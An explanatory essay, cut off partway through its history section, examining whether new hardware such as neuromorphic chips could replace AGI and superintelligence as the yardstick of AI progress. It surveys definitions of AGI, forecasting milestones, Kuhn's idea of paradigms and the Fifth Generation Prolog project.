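# Whether a new computing paradigm, such as neuromorphic hardware, could displace AGI and superintelligence as the measure of AI progress

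## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Definitions vary, but much of the AI field describes its progress as movement towards AGI and then superintelligence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call human-level AGI a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organizations. The usual approach is to train large neural networks, a method called deep learning, with more computing power every year.

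Some researchers and companies instead expect the next large advance to come from new physical machines and new theories of what computing is. Their strongest argument is that digital computers use only one physical effect, the switching of a circuit between two stable states. Matter also oscillates, forms patterns and changes phase, and a machine could use any of these effects to compute. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel, 2023) traces digital technology's energy problem to its reliance on one effect. On this view, existing theory is a poor guide to the new machines because its founder, Alan Turing, modelled a mathematician working with pencil and paper. A brain spends most of its time on other tasks, such as turning a large volume of sensory input into signals for hundreds of muscles while a person walks to the refrigerator.

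*Are We Waiting for the Next Computational Paradigm?*, a post on Springer Nature's community site for researchers, attributes recent gains in AI mainly to scale, data and engineering built on old theory. AGI is also a doubtful guide for research. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) calls it arbitrary to define AGI as a target point on a capability trajectory. A field with new machines and matching theory would have new problems to work on and would stop measuring its progress by its distance from AGI.

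Few of the people who supply these pieces draw that last conclusion. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) comes closest. It proposes starting from the physical properties of a material and the behaviour a designer wants from the whole system, instead of engineering human-like agents. Jaeger and colleagues want a new theory of computing, which is different from a new measure of AI progress.

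### Three separate claims

The rival view combines three claims. A "platform" here means a kind of machine and the programming tools and methods that suit it.

- (a) The next large advance in AI will come from a new physical platform.
- (b) AGI and superintelligence are not well-defined targets.
- (c) A new platform would lead the field to judge progress in other terms.

Each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a new chip cuts AI's energy use a thousandfold, everyone agrees on what AGI is, and laboratories use the savings to reach it sooner. Then only (a) is true. Many people already expect new hardware to matter while keeping AGI or superintelligence as the goal. Genewein and colleagues list brain-inspired hardware and analog computing among the possible shifts on the way from AGI to superintelligence. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents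 brain-inspired computing as a source of design principles for the next generation of AGI systems.

Claim (b) could be true on its own if today's chips kept producing all the large gains while researchers argued about what AGI meant. But a vague target can last a long time. *Creating Intelligence*, for example, calls the usual definition of AGI arbitrary but still lays out a path to AGI through biology.

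Claim (c) is a conditional, so it can be true even if the new platform never arrives, just as it can be true that cheap fusion power would transform energy policy even if no one ever builds a reactor. Claim (c) also does not depend on (b), since sciences have dropped intelligible goals before.

New hardware could displace AGI as the main measure of progress only if (a) and (c) are both true, at least in the weak sense that some important new platform arrives. Claim (b) would help, since people give up a vague measure more easily than a precise one, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Keeping (a) and (c) separate matters because evidence for (a) is much easier to find and can be mistaken for evidence for (c).

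### The machines and methods in question

Nearly all computers follow the von Neumann architecture, which separates memory from the processor, so every number must move between them before the processor can use it. In AI, moving this data is often the main constraint. A language model with 70 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. If it uses every weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), the machine must read all 70 gigabytes per token. With memory that delivers 7 terabytes a second, a machine generating one token at a time for a single user can produce at most 100 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. The industry analyst Jon Peddie, in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, describes how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached this limit at around a thousand tokens a second. Nvidia turned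 to technology from the chip company Groq, whose chips hold only 500 megabytes each but read them at 150 terabytes a second.

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. During training, the computer measures the error in the network's output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's leading systems first learn to predict large amounts of human-generated data, then go through several stages of fine-tuning, after which their weights stay fixed. Extra computation when the system is used, for example on step-by-step reasoning, improves the answers further.

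Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which breaks into huge numbers of small sums that a machine can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit it well because they pack many simple processors side by side. Saphra, Cho and colleagues recount in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) that chip makers had turned to parallel designs once shrinking a transistor no longer cut its power use in proportion. Researchers then repurposed GPUs to train neural networks. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of outcome the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines. The fit is now partly circular. In *The next substrate for intelligence*, a presentation for the startup Unconventional AI, Sriram Krishnamoorthy points out that researchers use matrix multiplication because current hardware does it well, while vendors optimize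 for it because researchers use it.

Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters (a model's weights, mostly). The returns are regular but expensive: in machine translation, Saphra and colleagues note, each equal step in accuracy took a doubling of the training data. Genewein and colleagues break the growth in computing for AI into three yearly factors. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given result needs) about 3 times. Multiplied together, these give

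1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute".

Better hardware is the smallest of those factors. Unconventional AI aims to improve energy efficiency a thousandfold within five years, which is ambitious for a company with fewer than 50 employees, by The Next Web's count. At 1.5 times a year, ordinary progress in chips would take about 17 years to produce a thousandfold gain, while all three factors together would take three. (The comparison is rough because energy and dollars are different units.) Complete success would therefore be a major advance in hardware, but existing accounts could treat it as one more multiplier on effective compute and still measure progress by distance from AGI.

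Neuromorphic hardware uses circuits modeled on features of the brain. Memory sits beside or inside the processing elements, and in many designs the units send brief pulses, called spikes, only when they have a signal to send. Jaeger and colleagues give an example of the possible gain in efficiency. A digital computer simulating a neural network needs hundreds of transistor switching events to update the effect of one connection on one neuron. In a grid of memristors, components whose electrical resistance stores a value, a single voltage pulse does the equivalent. The term "neuromorphic" covers quite different machines, however. Peddie judges that spike-based chips are much better suited to sparse sensor signals than to the dense arithmetic of language models.

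### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

People on both sides of this argument often speak of a "new paradigm", a phrase that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described mature sciences as alternating between long periods of normal work under one paradigm and revolutions in which an incompatible paradigm replaces it. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a model achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to approach them, and is the standard by which scientists judge a solution. Kuhn also used the word more broadly, for what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work.

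Kuhn claims that a new paradigm changes which problems count, and this is the part of his account that bears on AI. His main example is gravity. Many seventeenth-century scientists allowed only explanations in which particles push on one another by contact, so Newton's attraction across empty space looked like a return to magic. Newton and many of his successors searched for a mechanism behind it. They found none, but they could not do without the *Principia*. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter, and a theory of gravity no longer had to supply a mechanism.

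Chemistry also changed what it expected a theory to explain. Before Lavoisier, chemists were supposed to explain why substances have the qualities they do, and the theory of phlogiston, a supposed principle of combustion, explained why the metals resemble one another. Lavoisier's chemistry gave up that explanation, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count such gaps against a theory. Physicists later stopped trying to design a mechanical ether to carry light waves, which had been a standard problem for some of Maxwell's ablest contemporaries.

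Kuhn insisted that the discarded problems were legitimate. Scientists later returned to some of them. Einstein explained gravitational attraction, and quantum mechanics let chemists explain the colours of compounds. If researchers abandoned AGI as physicists abandoned the ether, that alone would not show that AGI had been a muddled goal or that researchers would never return to it.

Kuhn also explained why arguments between paradigms are hard to settle. No paradigm solves every problem it sets, so the dispute depends on a question of values: "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" In AI, one laboratory might count completed software projects while another measures energy used per operation. Each could win by its own measure, and no experiment would show which measure to prefer.

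Still, Kuhn's ideas need to be applied to AI with some care, because he was writing about the natural sciences, whereas much of AI is engineering, with customers who care about price. He also thought that a revolution requires a prior sense that the old paradigm has stopped working. Deep learning has weaknesses that could contribute to that sense. *Creating Intelligence* names energy efficiency and continuous learning as traits that evolution has optimized and current AI lacks. But deep learning is hardly in crisis. Genewein and colleagues list among its recent products a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also report fairly broad agreement that the current method falls short of AGI, and most researchers have responded by extending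 it.

In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn reserved the word "puzzle" for problems that a community can assume have a solution. He gave a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that may not qualify. AGI looks more like these than like a puzzle. The puzzles of deep learning are smaller, such as lowering prediction error, improving a benchmark score or completing a longer task. New hardware could change all of these puzzles without changing the distant goal of AGI.

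The chip industry uses "paradigm" more loosely, for a new kind of processor. Peddie's title mentions AGI, but his subject is memory bandwidth, tokens per second and watts. The photonic processors he discusses, which compute with light, would perform the same matrix multiplications as a GPU and probably share a rack with one. He expects neither photonic nor neuromorphic chips to displace Nvidia before 2028. Such a change could be worth a lot of money, but in Kuhn's terms it is normal science with better equipment, because the problems and standards of success stay the same.

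### Three questions for every platform

The same questions apply to each platform, past or present.

1. Did it do valued work better or more cheaply?
2. Did it bring its own theory of computation or intelligence?
3. Did it change what the field counted as progress?

The first is a test of claim (a). It requires comparing the new hardware with the best conventional machine of the day, on work that people already wanted done, and counting the effort of switching. That effort can be large. Peddie points out that users of photonic chips would have to rewrite software, recheck numerical precision and redesign how they deploy models.

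The second question needs a standard for what counts as a theory. Dominic Horsman and colleagues have proposed a minimal account of physical computing, which *Neuromorphic Programming* (2024) adopts. A machine M computes a function f if someone knows a way E to encode an input as a physical signal and a way D to decode the response, such that

D(M(E(x))) ≈ f(x).

Almost any responsive object can satisfy this for some function. An engineer also needs a method for turning the function a user wants into a machine that performs it. Digital computing has such a method. Jaeger and colleagues observe that a single theory, which fits in one textbook, covers every step from a sum on a pocket calculator down to the switching of its bits. Neuromorphic hardware has no universally accepted abstract model, according to *Neuromorphic Programming*. Jaeger and colleagues offer a candidate, fluent computing,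 which describes a machine as a hierarchy of continuously changing signals, but they present it as only a first step.

One may doubt that a new theory is needed. Jaeger and colleagues grant that a Turing machine, the abstract model behind digital computing, can simulate any physical system whose equations are known. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI system is fully described by its code and so can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. On that view, hardware affects only speed and cost, and the answer to the second question will always be no. Jaeger and colleagues reply that textbooks on Turing's theory describe logical steps and never mention seconds, while a brain or a steam-engine governor works by interacting continuously with events in real time. This shows that the theory is incomplete as a guide to building machines, but not that the new machines could reach a kind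 of intelligence that digital ones cannot.

The Springer Nature Communities post sorts the effects of new hardware similarly. A new substrate may speed up tasks that already make sense, open up a limited new niche or, rarely, lead to new ideas about computation itself. The post places most current progress in the first two groups. None of the three groups corresponds to the third question. A field can apply new ideas about computation to its old goal, so claim (c) needs its own evidence, drawn from the results researchers choose to report, the criteria funders use to award grants, and the terms in which governments set their targets.

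## Whether AGI and superintelligence can be defined precisely

A definition of AGI can set a threshold for judging whether a system has reached AGI, and it can provide a scale for measuring how far away other systems are. Measuring progress by distance from AGI requires both, but few definitions provide them.

### Universal intelligence

The most exact attempt came from the AI researchers Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula:

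Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
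- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a fairly long description. A crude learner that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed does better because it gains a little in almost every environment.

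However, nobody can compute the score Υ. Finding K(μ) means checking whether any shorter program also produces μ. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which ones. A 500-bit program for an environment shows that K is at most 500, but no general method can rule out a 400-bit program. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness, which no finite set of checks can confirm either. They suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent on a random sample of programs.

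The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. Suppose agent L always moves left and agent R always moves right. Environment A gives a reward of 1 if the first move is left, and nothing otherwise. Environment B does the same for a first move to the right.

Take any reference machine U and build a new machine, M, with two rules. If the program is the single bit 0, M runs environment A. If the program starts with ten 1s, M removes them and runs the rest exactly as U would. M can still run everything that U can, so it qualifies as a general-purpose computer. On M, environment A has a one-bit program and a weight of 2^(−1) = 0.5. Every other environment needs ten more bits than it did on U, which divides its weight by 1,024. The weights on U add up to at most 1, so all the other environments together now weigh at most 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Therefore

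score of L ≥ 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

score of R ≤ 0.5 × 0 + 0.001 = 0.001.

If we change M so that the bit 0 runs environment B instead, agent R scores at least 0.5 and agent L at most 0.001, although neither agent has changed.

Switching machines can greatly change the weights in Υ. The theorem usually offered as reassurance only limits the change in K to a fixed number of bits. Ten bits hardly matter when compressing a file of a million bits, but they change a weight in Υ by a factor of 1,024.

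Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved much stronger results of this kind. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ on a given machine. They showed that choosing a different machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Another choice of machine can bring the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter, who had co-written the original definition, now called the measure subjective.

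One can reply that machines like M are contrived. The 2007 paper acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but predicted that the effect would be small for highly capable agents if the machines were simple. That may well be right, but nobody has a good rule for which machines count as natural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine, but point out that someone must then choose the standard. The preference for simple environments is also disputed. It comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a basis for measuring intelligence.

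Universal intelligence also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They suspected that the score might be unimpressive compared with those of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in handling signals from human sense organs.

### Work and money

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what most people want to know, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". If AI outperforms people in 70 of 100 occupations, and those 70 pay 40% of all wages, it meets the definition by number of occupations but not by wages. What counts as valuable work can also change, because once software does a job very cheaply, the market may stop treating that job as valuable. The charter also doesn't say whether physical work such as plumbing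 and surgery counts, though the researcher Tim Dettmers insists that AGI must include it.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI for their contract, since reaching AGI would have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest technology. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as reached when OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Accountants can apply this test, but it has little to do with intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow product that everyone needs, and a fully general AI would never qualify if its owner gave it away.

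In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a declaration would matter less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, although OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still end once the panel verified the declaration. The panel could settle a contractual dispute, but its members would still have to decide what counts as AGI.

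### Comparison with people

AGI is often described as "human-level AI". In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks which humans and which capabilities this means. He prefers to define AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people, which is a far higher standard than matching an ordinary adult. The choice of definition greatly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

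*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other has five levels of performance: "emerging" systems match or slightly beat an unskilled person, "competent" ones reach the median skilled adult, "expert" ones the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" ones the 99th, and "superhuman" ones beat everyone. The paper placed the chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, at the "emerging" level of general AI. The percentiles are precise only for a specified list of tasks, which the paper left to later work.

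*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied such a list. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which is based on more than a century of factor analysis, the statistical study of which test scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI. The test items are adapted from tests that psychologists give to people, and range from working out what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to recalling the gist of a film after a delay.

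| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores have not kept pace with new models, perhaps partly because people have to run the assessment by hand. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for a frontier model from the 2025 table.

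The zeros for memory storage are the most interesting part of the table. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that retains nothing new between sessions deserves credit for general intelligence, however fast it is. Reynolds points out that many models compensate with huge context windows (the text a model can take in at once) or by retrieving information from external storage. Under equal weights, a system that could store no new long-term memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%.

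Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but a different formula can change how systems rank. When the domain scores are added, GPT-5 gets 57% and an imaginary system that scores 5 out of 10 in every domain gets 50%. Under the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), which penalizes low scores more heavily, GPT-5 gets zero because it scored zero in at least one domain, while the imaginary system still gets 50%. This is a milder version of the problem with universal intelligence, where the choice of weights determined which agent ranked higher.

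The choice of average makes no difference at 100%, though, because any sensible average gives 100% to a system with full marks in every domain and to no other. The definition therefore works much better as a threshold than as a scale. A laboratory can say with some confidence that GPT-5 was not AGI by this standard, but the claim that it was 57% of the way there depends on how the domain scores are averaged.

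The choice of domains also affects what a score of 100% means. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains, such as smell, touch and movement, from a standard list of sixteen because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also left out specialist know-how, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do an accountant's job.

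*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes rules for judging definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth. The domains came from earlier work in psychology, so nobody can drop one unnoticed after seeing how a favoured system performs. But its developers still chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and they need to disclose those choices. The test also covers many domains without requiring a system to cope with conditions unlike anything in its training.

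Supporters of brain-inspired chips often say that brains learn continuously and current AI does not. A chip that solved this problem could raise an AGI score by up to ten points on the table's scale, so its success would count as progress towards AGI.

### Superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in 1965, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions make it easier to show that a machine falls short than that it qualifies. A machine fails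 Good's definition if people keep up with it in even one important domain, but no finite list of domains in which it outperforms people can prove that it meets either definition.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to replace these broad descriptions with a series of milestones. Several of them turn on decisions a company might make:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it.
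- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This wording comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional. The gap must be twice as large, again across nearly all cognitive work.

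The SAR test compares AI alone with people alone. A company could prefer the AI and still benefit from keeping a few people. The group's 2025 description was stricter, requiring AI that makes all human researchers obsolete. The difference could matter a lot to anyone planning around a date.

The definition of ASI has a deeper problem, because "twice as large" requires a scale on which gaps have a fixed meaning. Suppose the median professional scores 50 on some test, the best human 60 and an AI 80. The best human leads the median professional by 10 points and the AI leads the best human by 20, so the AI just qualifies. On a logarithmic scale, which keeps the results in the same order, the second gap is only about 1.6 times the first, so the AI no longer qualifies. Chess ratings come close to giving gaps a fixed meaning, since a given difference in rating predicts a given share of points, but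 no similar scale exists for writing history or judging a business plan.

The milestones have still made forecasts much more specific. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50%.

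The main reason for the change was a study of the AI company Anthropic by the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

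Their methods give different dates for SAR. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people compare "timelines" when one person means a particular capability and another means the point at which humans lose control.

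Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar milestone, which is met when overall progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's study to mean that Anthropic already had. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so people can easily disagree about whether it has been met. But they are disagreeing about a rate that they could measure better without deciding what intelligence is.

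Even when a milestone has a clear operational definition, the evidence for how far away it is can be poor. The AI Futures Project used to use METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that an AI can complete, to predict when the Automated Coder milestone would be reached. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite one would.

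### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. There is no obvious way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly sees human minds the same way, as one peculiar bundle of abilities that evolved for survival on this planet.

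Kelly is right about the animals, but superiority does not always need a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every dimension, and better on some, it is ahead whatever weights we give them. Probably neither a squirrel nor a parrot is ahead of the other in this way. An AI that equalled or beat the best human experts at every cognitive task would be ahead of every person in this way, at least on those tasks. Kelly's objection is therefore a serious problem for AGI percentages and for the "twice as large" gap in ASI, but much less of one for TED-AI or Good's definition.

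Kelly's second argument is that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. That prediction now looks weak, since Genewein and colleagues' examples of what current AI can do include both a proof in quantum computing theory and the translation of a very large program. Kelly also argues that a mind running on silicon will think differently from one made of living tissue, because all general-purpose computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. Even if that is true, it is no reason to stop comparing what the two can do.

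In December 2025 the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun made a related objection. He argued that "general" is the wrong word for human-level AI, since human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general to us only because we cannot imagine the problems we are unable to grasp. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He noted that people whose ancestors evolved to hunt and gather invented chess and modern science. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that what matters is how well a system performs with limited resources.

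LeCun seems right that "general" is the wrong word for human intelligence. Legg and Hutter also called the brain quite specialized in their paper defining universal intelligence. Hassabis's standard, capacity in principle, is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any learning program, so the standard cannot distinguish a laptop from a scientist. His examples are more persuasive than this standard. People learn trades that their ancestors never practised, and an AI that could learn nearly any new job as well as a person can would differ in an important way from one that could not, whether or not anyone called that ability "general intelligence".

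Vagueness alone is a weak objection for the same reason. No particular minute separates day from night, yet noon differs from midnight, and a city can still decide when to turn on the street lights. GPT-4, with no points for on-the-spot reasoning or memory storage, was clearly short of matching an educated adult. An AI that ran every department of a large company for a decade without help would clearly be past most proposed thresholds. People can disagree about the cases in between and still have a useful concept, at least until a contract or a law depends on one of those cases. (Whether AGI would be a good goal even with a perfect definition is a separate argument.)

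### Which definitions a real system could fail

| Definition | Could a real system fail it? |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No. It has no pass mark, and nobody can compute the score |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes in clear cases; close cases depend on how one counts work |
| The reported $100 billion test | Yes, for reasons that may have nothing to do with intelligence |
| *Levels of AGI* | Yes, once someone fixes the list of tasks |
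| *A Definition of AGI* | Yes, and GPT-5 did |
| Good and Bostrom | Yes. An important domain where people keep up refutes Good's, and several refute Bostrom's |
| Automated Coder and SAR | Yes, if a company would still choose the people |
| TED-AI | Yes, by losing to experts at a substantial range of tasks |
| ASI as a doubled gap | Only on tasks with a scale that gives gaps a fixed meaning |
| Capacity to learn anything computable | Hardly. Any programmable computer passes if it has enough memory |

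Claim (b), that AGI and superintelligence are not well-defined targets, is therefore too broad. Several definitions are clear enough that we could tell if a system didn't meet them. But the definitions differ, so someone who announces AGI without naming one has told us little. The claim is stronger when AGI is used as a scale, because any figure for the remaining distance depends on how different abilities are weighted, and nobody has a compelling reason to prefer one weighting over another.

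Forecasters have responded to the vagueness of these terms by moving to narrower milestones, which didn't require a new kind of computer. These milestones only partly displace AGI and superintelligence, because SAR and TED-AI are still defined relative to the best human performance, and the people who use them still treat superintelligence as the next milestone.

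## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the Lisp machines

In 1982 the Japanese government launched Fifth Generation Computer Systems, an AI project to build a computer with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. This target made no reference to human ability. The project is the clearest past case of people designing hardware together with a theory of intelligence. In the United States, companies were already selling computers built to run Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. By the early 1990s ordinary computers had overtaken both kinds of machine.

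### Reasoning as logical inference

The theory was that knowledge consists of statements and reasoning means deducing new statements from them. In 1972 Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski found a way to write logical statements so that a theorem prover could run them as a program, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts. This approach is called logic programming, and its best-known language is Prolog. The programmer writes down what is true, and the computer looks for a proof of whatever the user asks.

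Here is a Prolog program with two facts and one rule:

`parent(ann, bob).`
`parent(bob, cara).`
`grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).`

Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Cara. In the rule, ":-" means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for unknowns. To find Ann's grandchild, the user enters `grandparent(ann, W)`, and Prolog works through three goals:

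1. `grandparent(ann, W)` matches the rule, which leaves two conditions to prove.
2. `parent(ann, Y)` matches the first fact, so Y is Bob.
3. `parent(bob, W)` matches the second fact, so W is Cara.

Each goal the program calls counts as one logical inference, so reaching the answer takes three inferences. A machine that performs a million logical inferences per second (LIPS) would take three microseconds.

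Suppose Ann has another child, Dan, who has no children and comes first in the list of facts. Prolog tries Dan, finds no child of his, then goes back and tries Bob, which brings the count to four. This is called backtracking, and Prolog does it without the programmer having to describe the search.

Developers usually measured LIPS by reversing a list of 30 items in a deliberately simple way: reverse everything after the first item, then put the first item at the end. The reversing procedure calls itself on shorter and shorter lists, from 30 items down to none, which makes 31 calls. Adding an item to the end of a list of k items takes k + 1 calls, and k runs from 0 to 29. The total is

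31 + (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 31 + 465 = 496 inferences.

DEC-10 Prolog, the leading system of the late 1970s, took 53.7 milliseconds to do this, or about 9,200 LIPS. These timings come from *1983–1993*, the computer scientist Peter Van Roy's 1993 history of Prolog systems. Van Roy says LIPS is an unreliable measure of performance because some calls involve much more work than others.

### The Fifth Generation project

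Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent three years planning the Fifth Generation project, and its committees held well over a hundred meetings. One motive was prestige. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited in 1982, wrote at the time that the project would answer accusations that Japan only exploited imported knowledge. According to an overview by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), the planners wanted to abandon the von Neumann design and build parallel machines that drew inferences from large stores of knowledge. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software.

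MITI and Japanese computer companies set up a research institute, ICOT, to run the project, which was planned to last ten years but took eleven. MITI budgeted about 8 billion yen for basic technology, 22 billion for subsystems and 25 billion for the full prototype and its evaluation. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) and the number of young engineers at around 100.

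ICOT first built single-user Prolog workstations, the PSI series. The first model was running in December 1983. It ran at 5 MHz and had 80 megabytes of memory, which was huge for the time. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 of the first model and more than 500 of the second.

Parallel computing was harder to combine with Prolog. Furukawa saw a serious problem in Prolog's lack of concurrency, the ability to run many interacting processes at once. ICOT therefore switched to a new language, KL1, based on work by Shapiro and by ICOT's Kazunori Ueda. KL1 simplified matters by dropping backtracking. Once a clause passes its opening test, a KL1 program commits to it. In the family example, it could settle on Dan and never reach Bob unless the programmer wrote out the search. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* argues that by dropping backtracking, the project lost much of Prolog's elegance and usefulness,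 and probably some of its influence.

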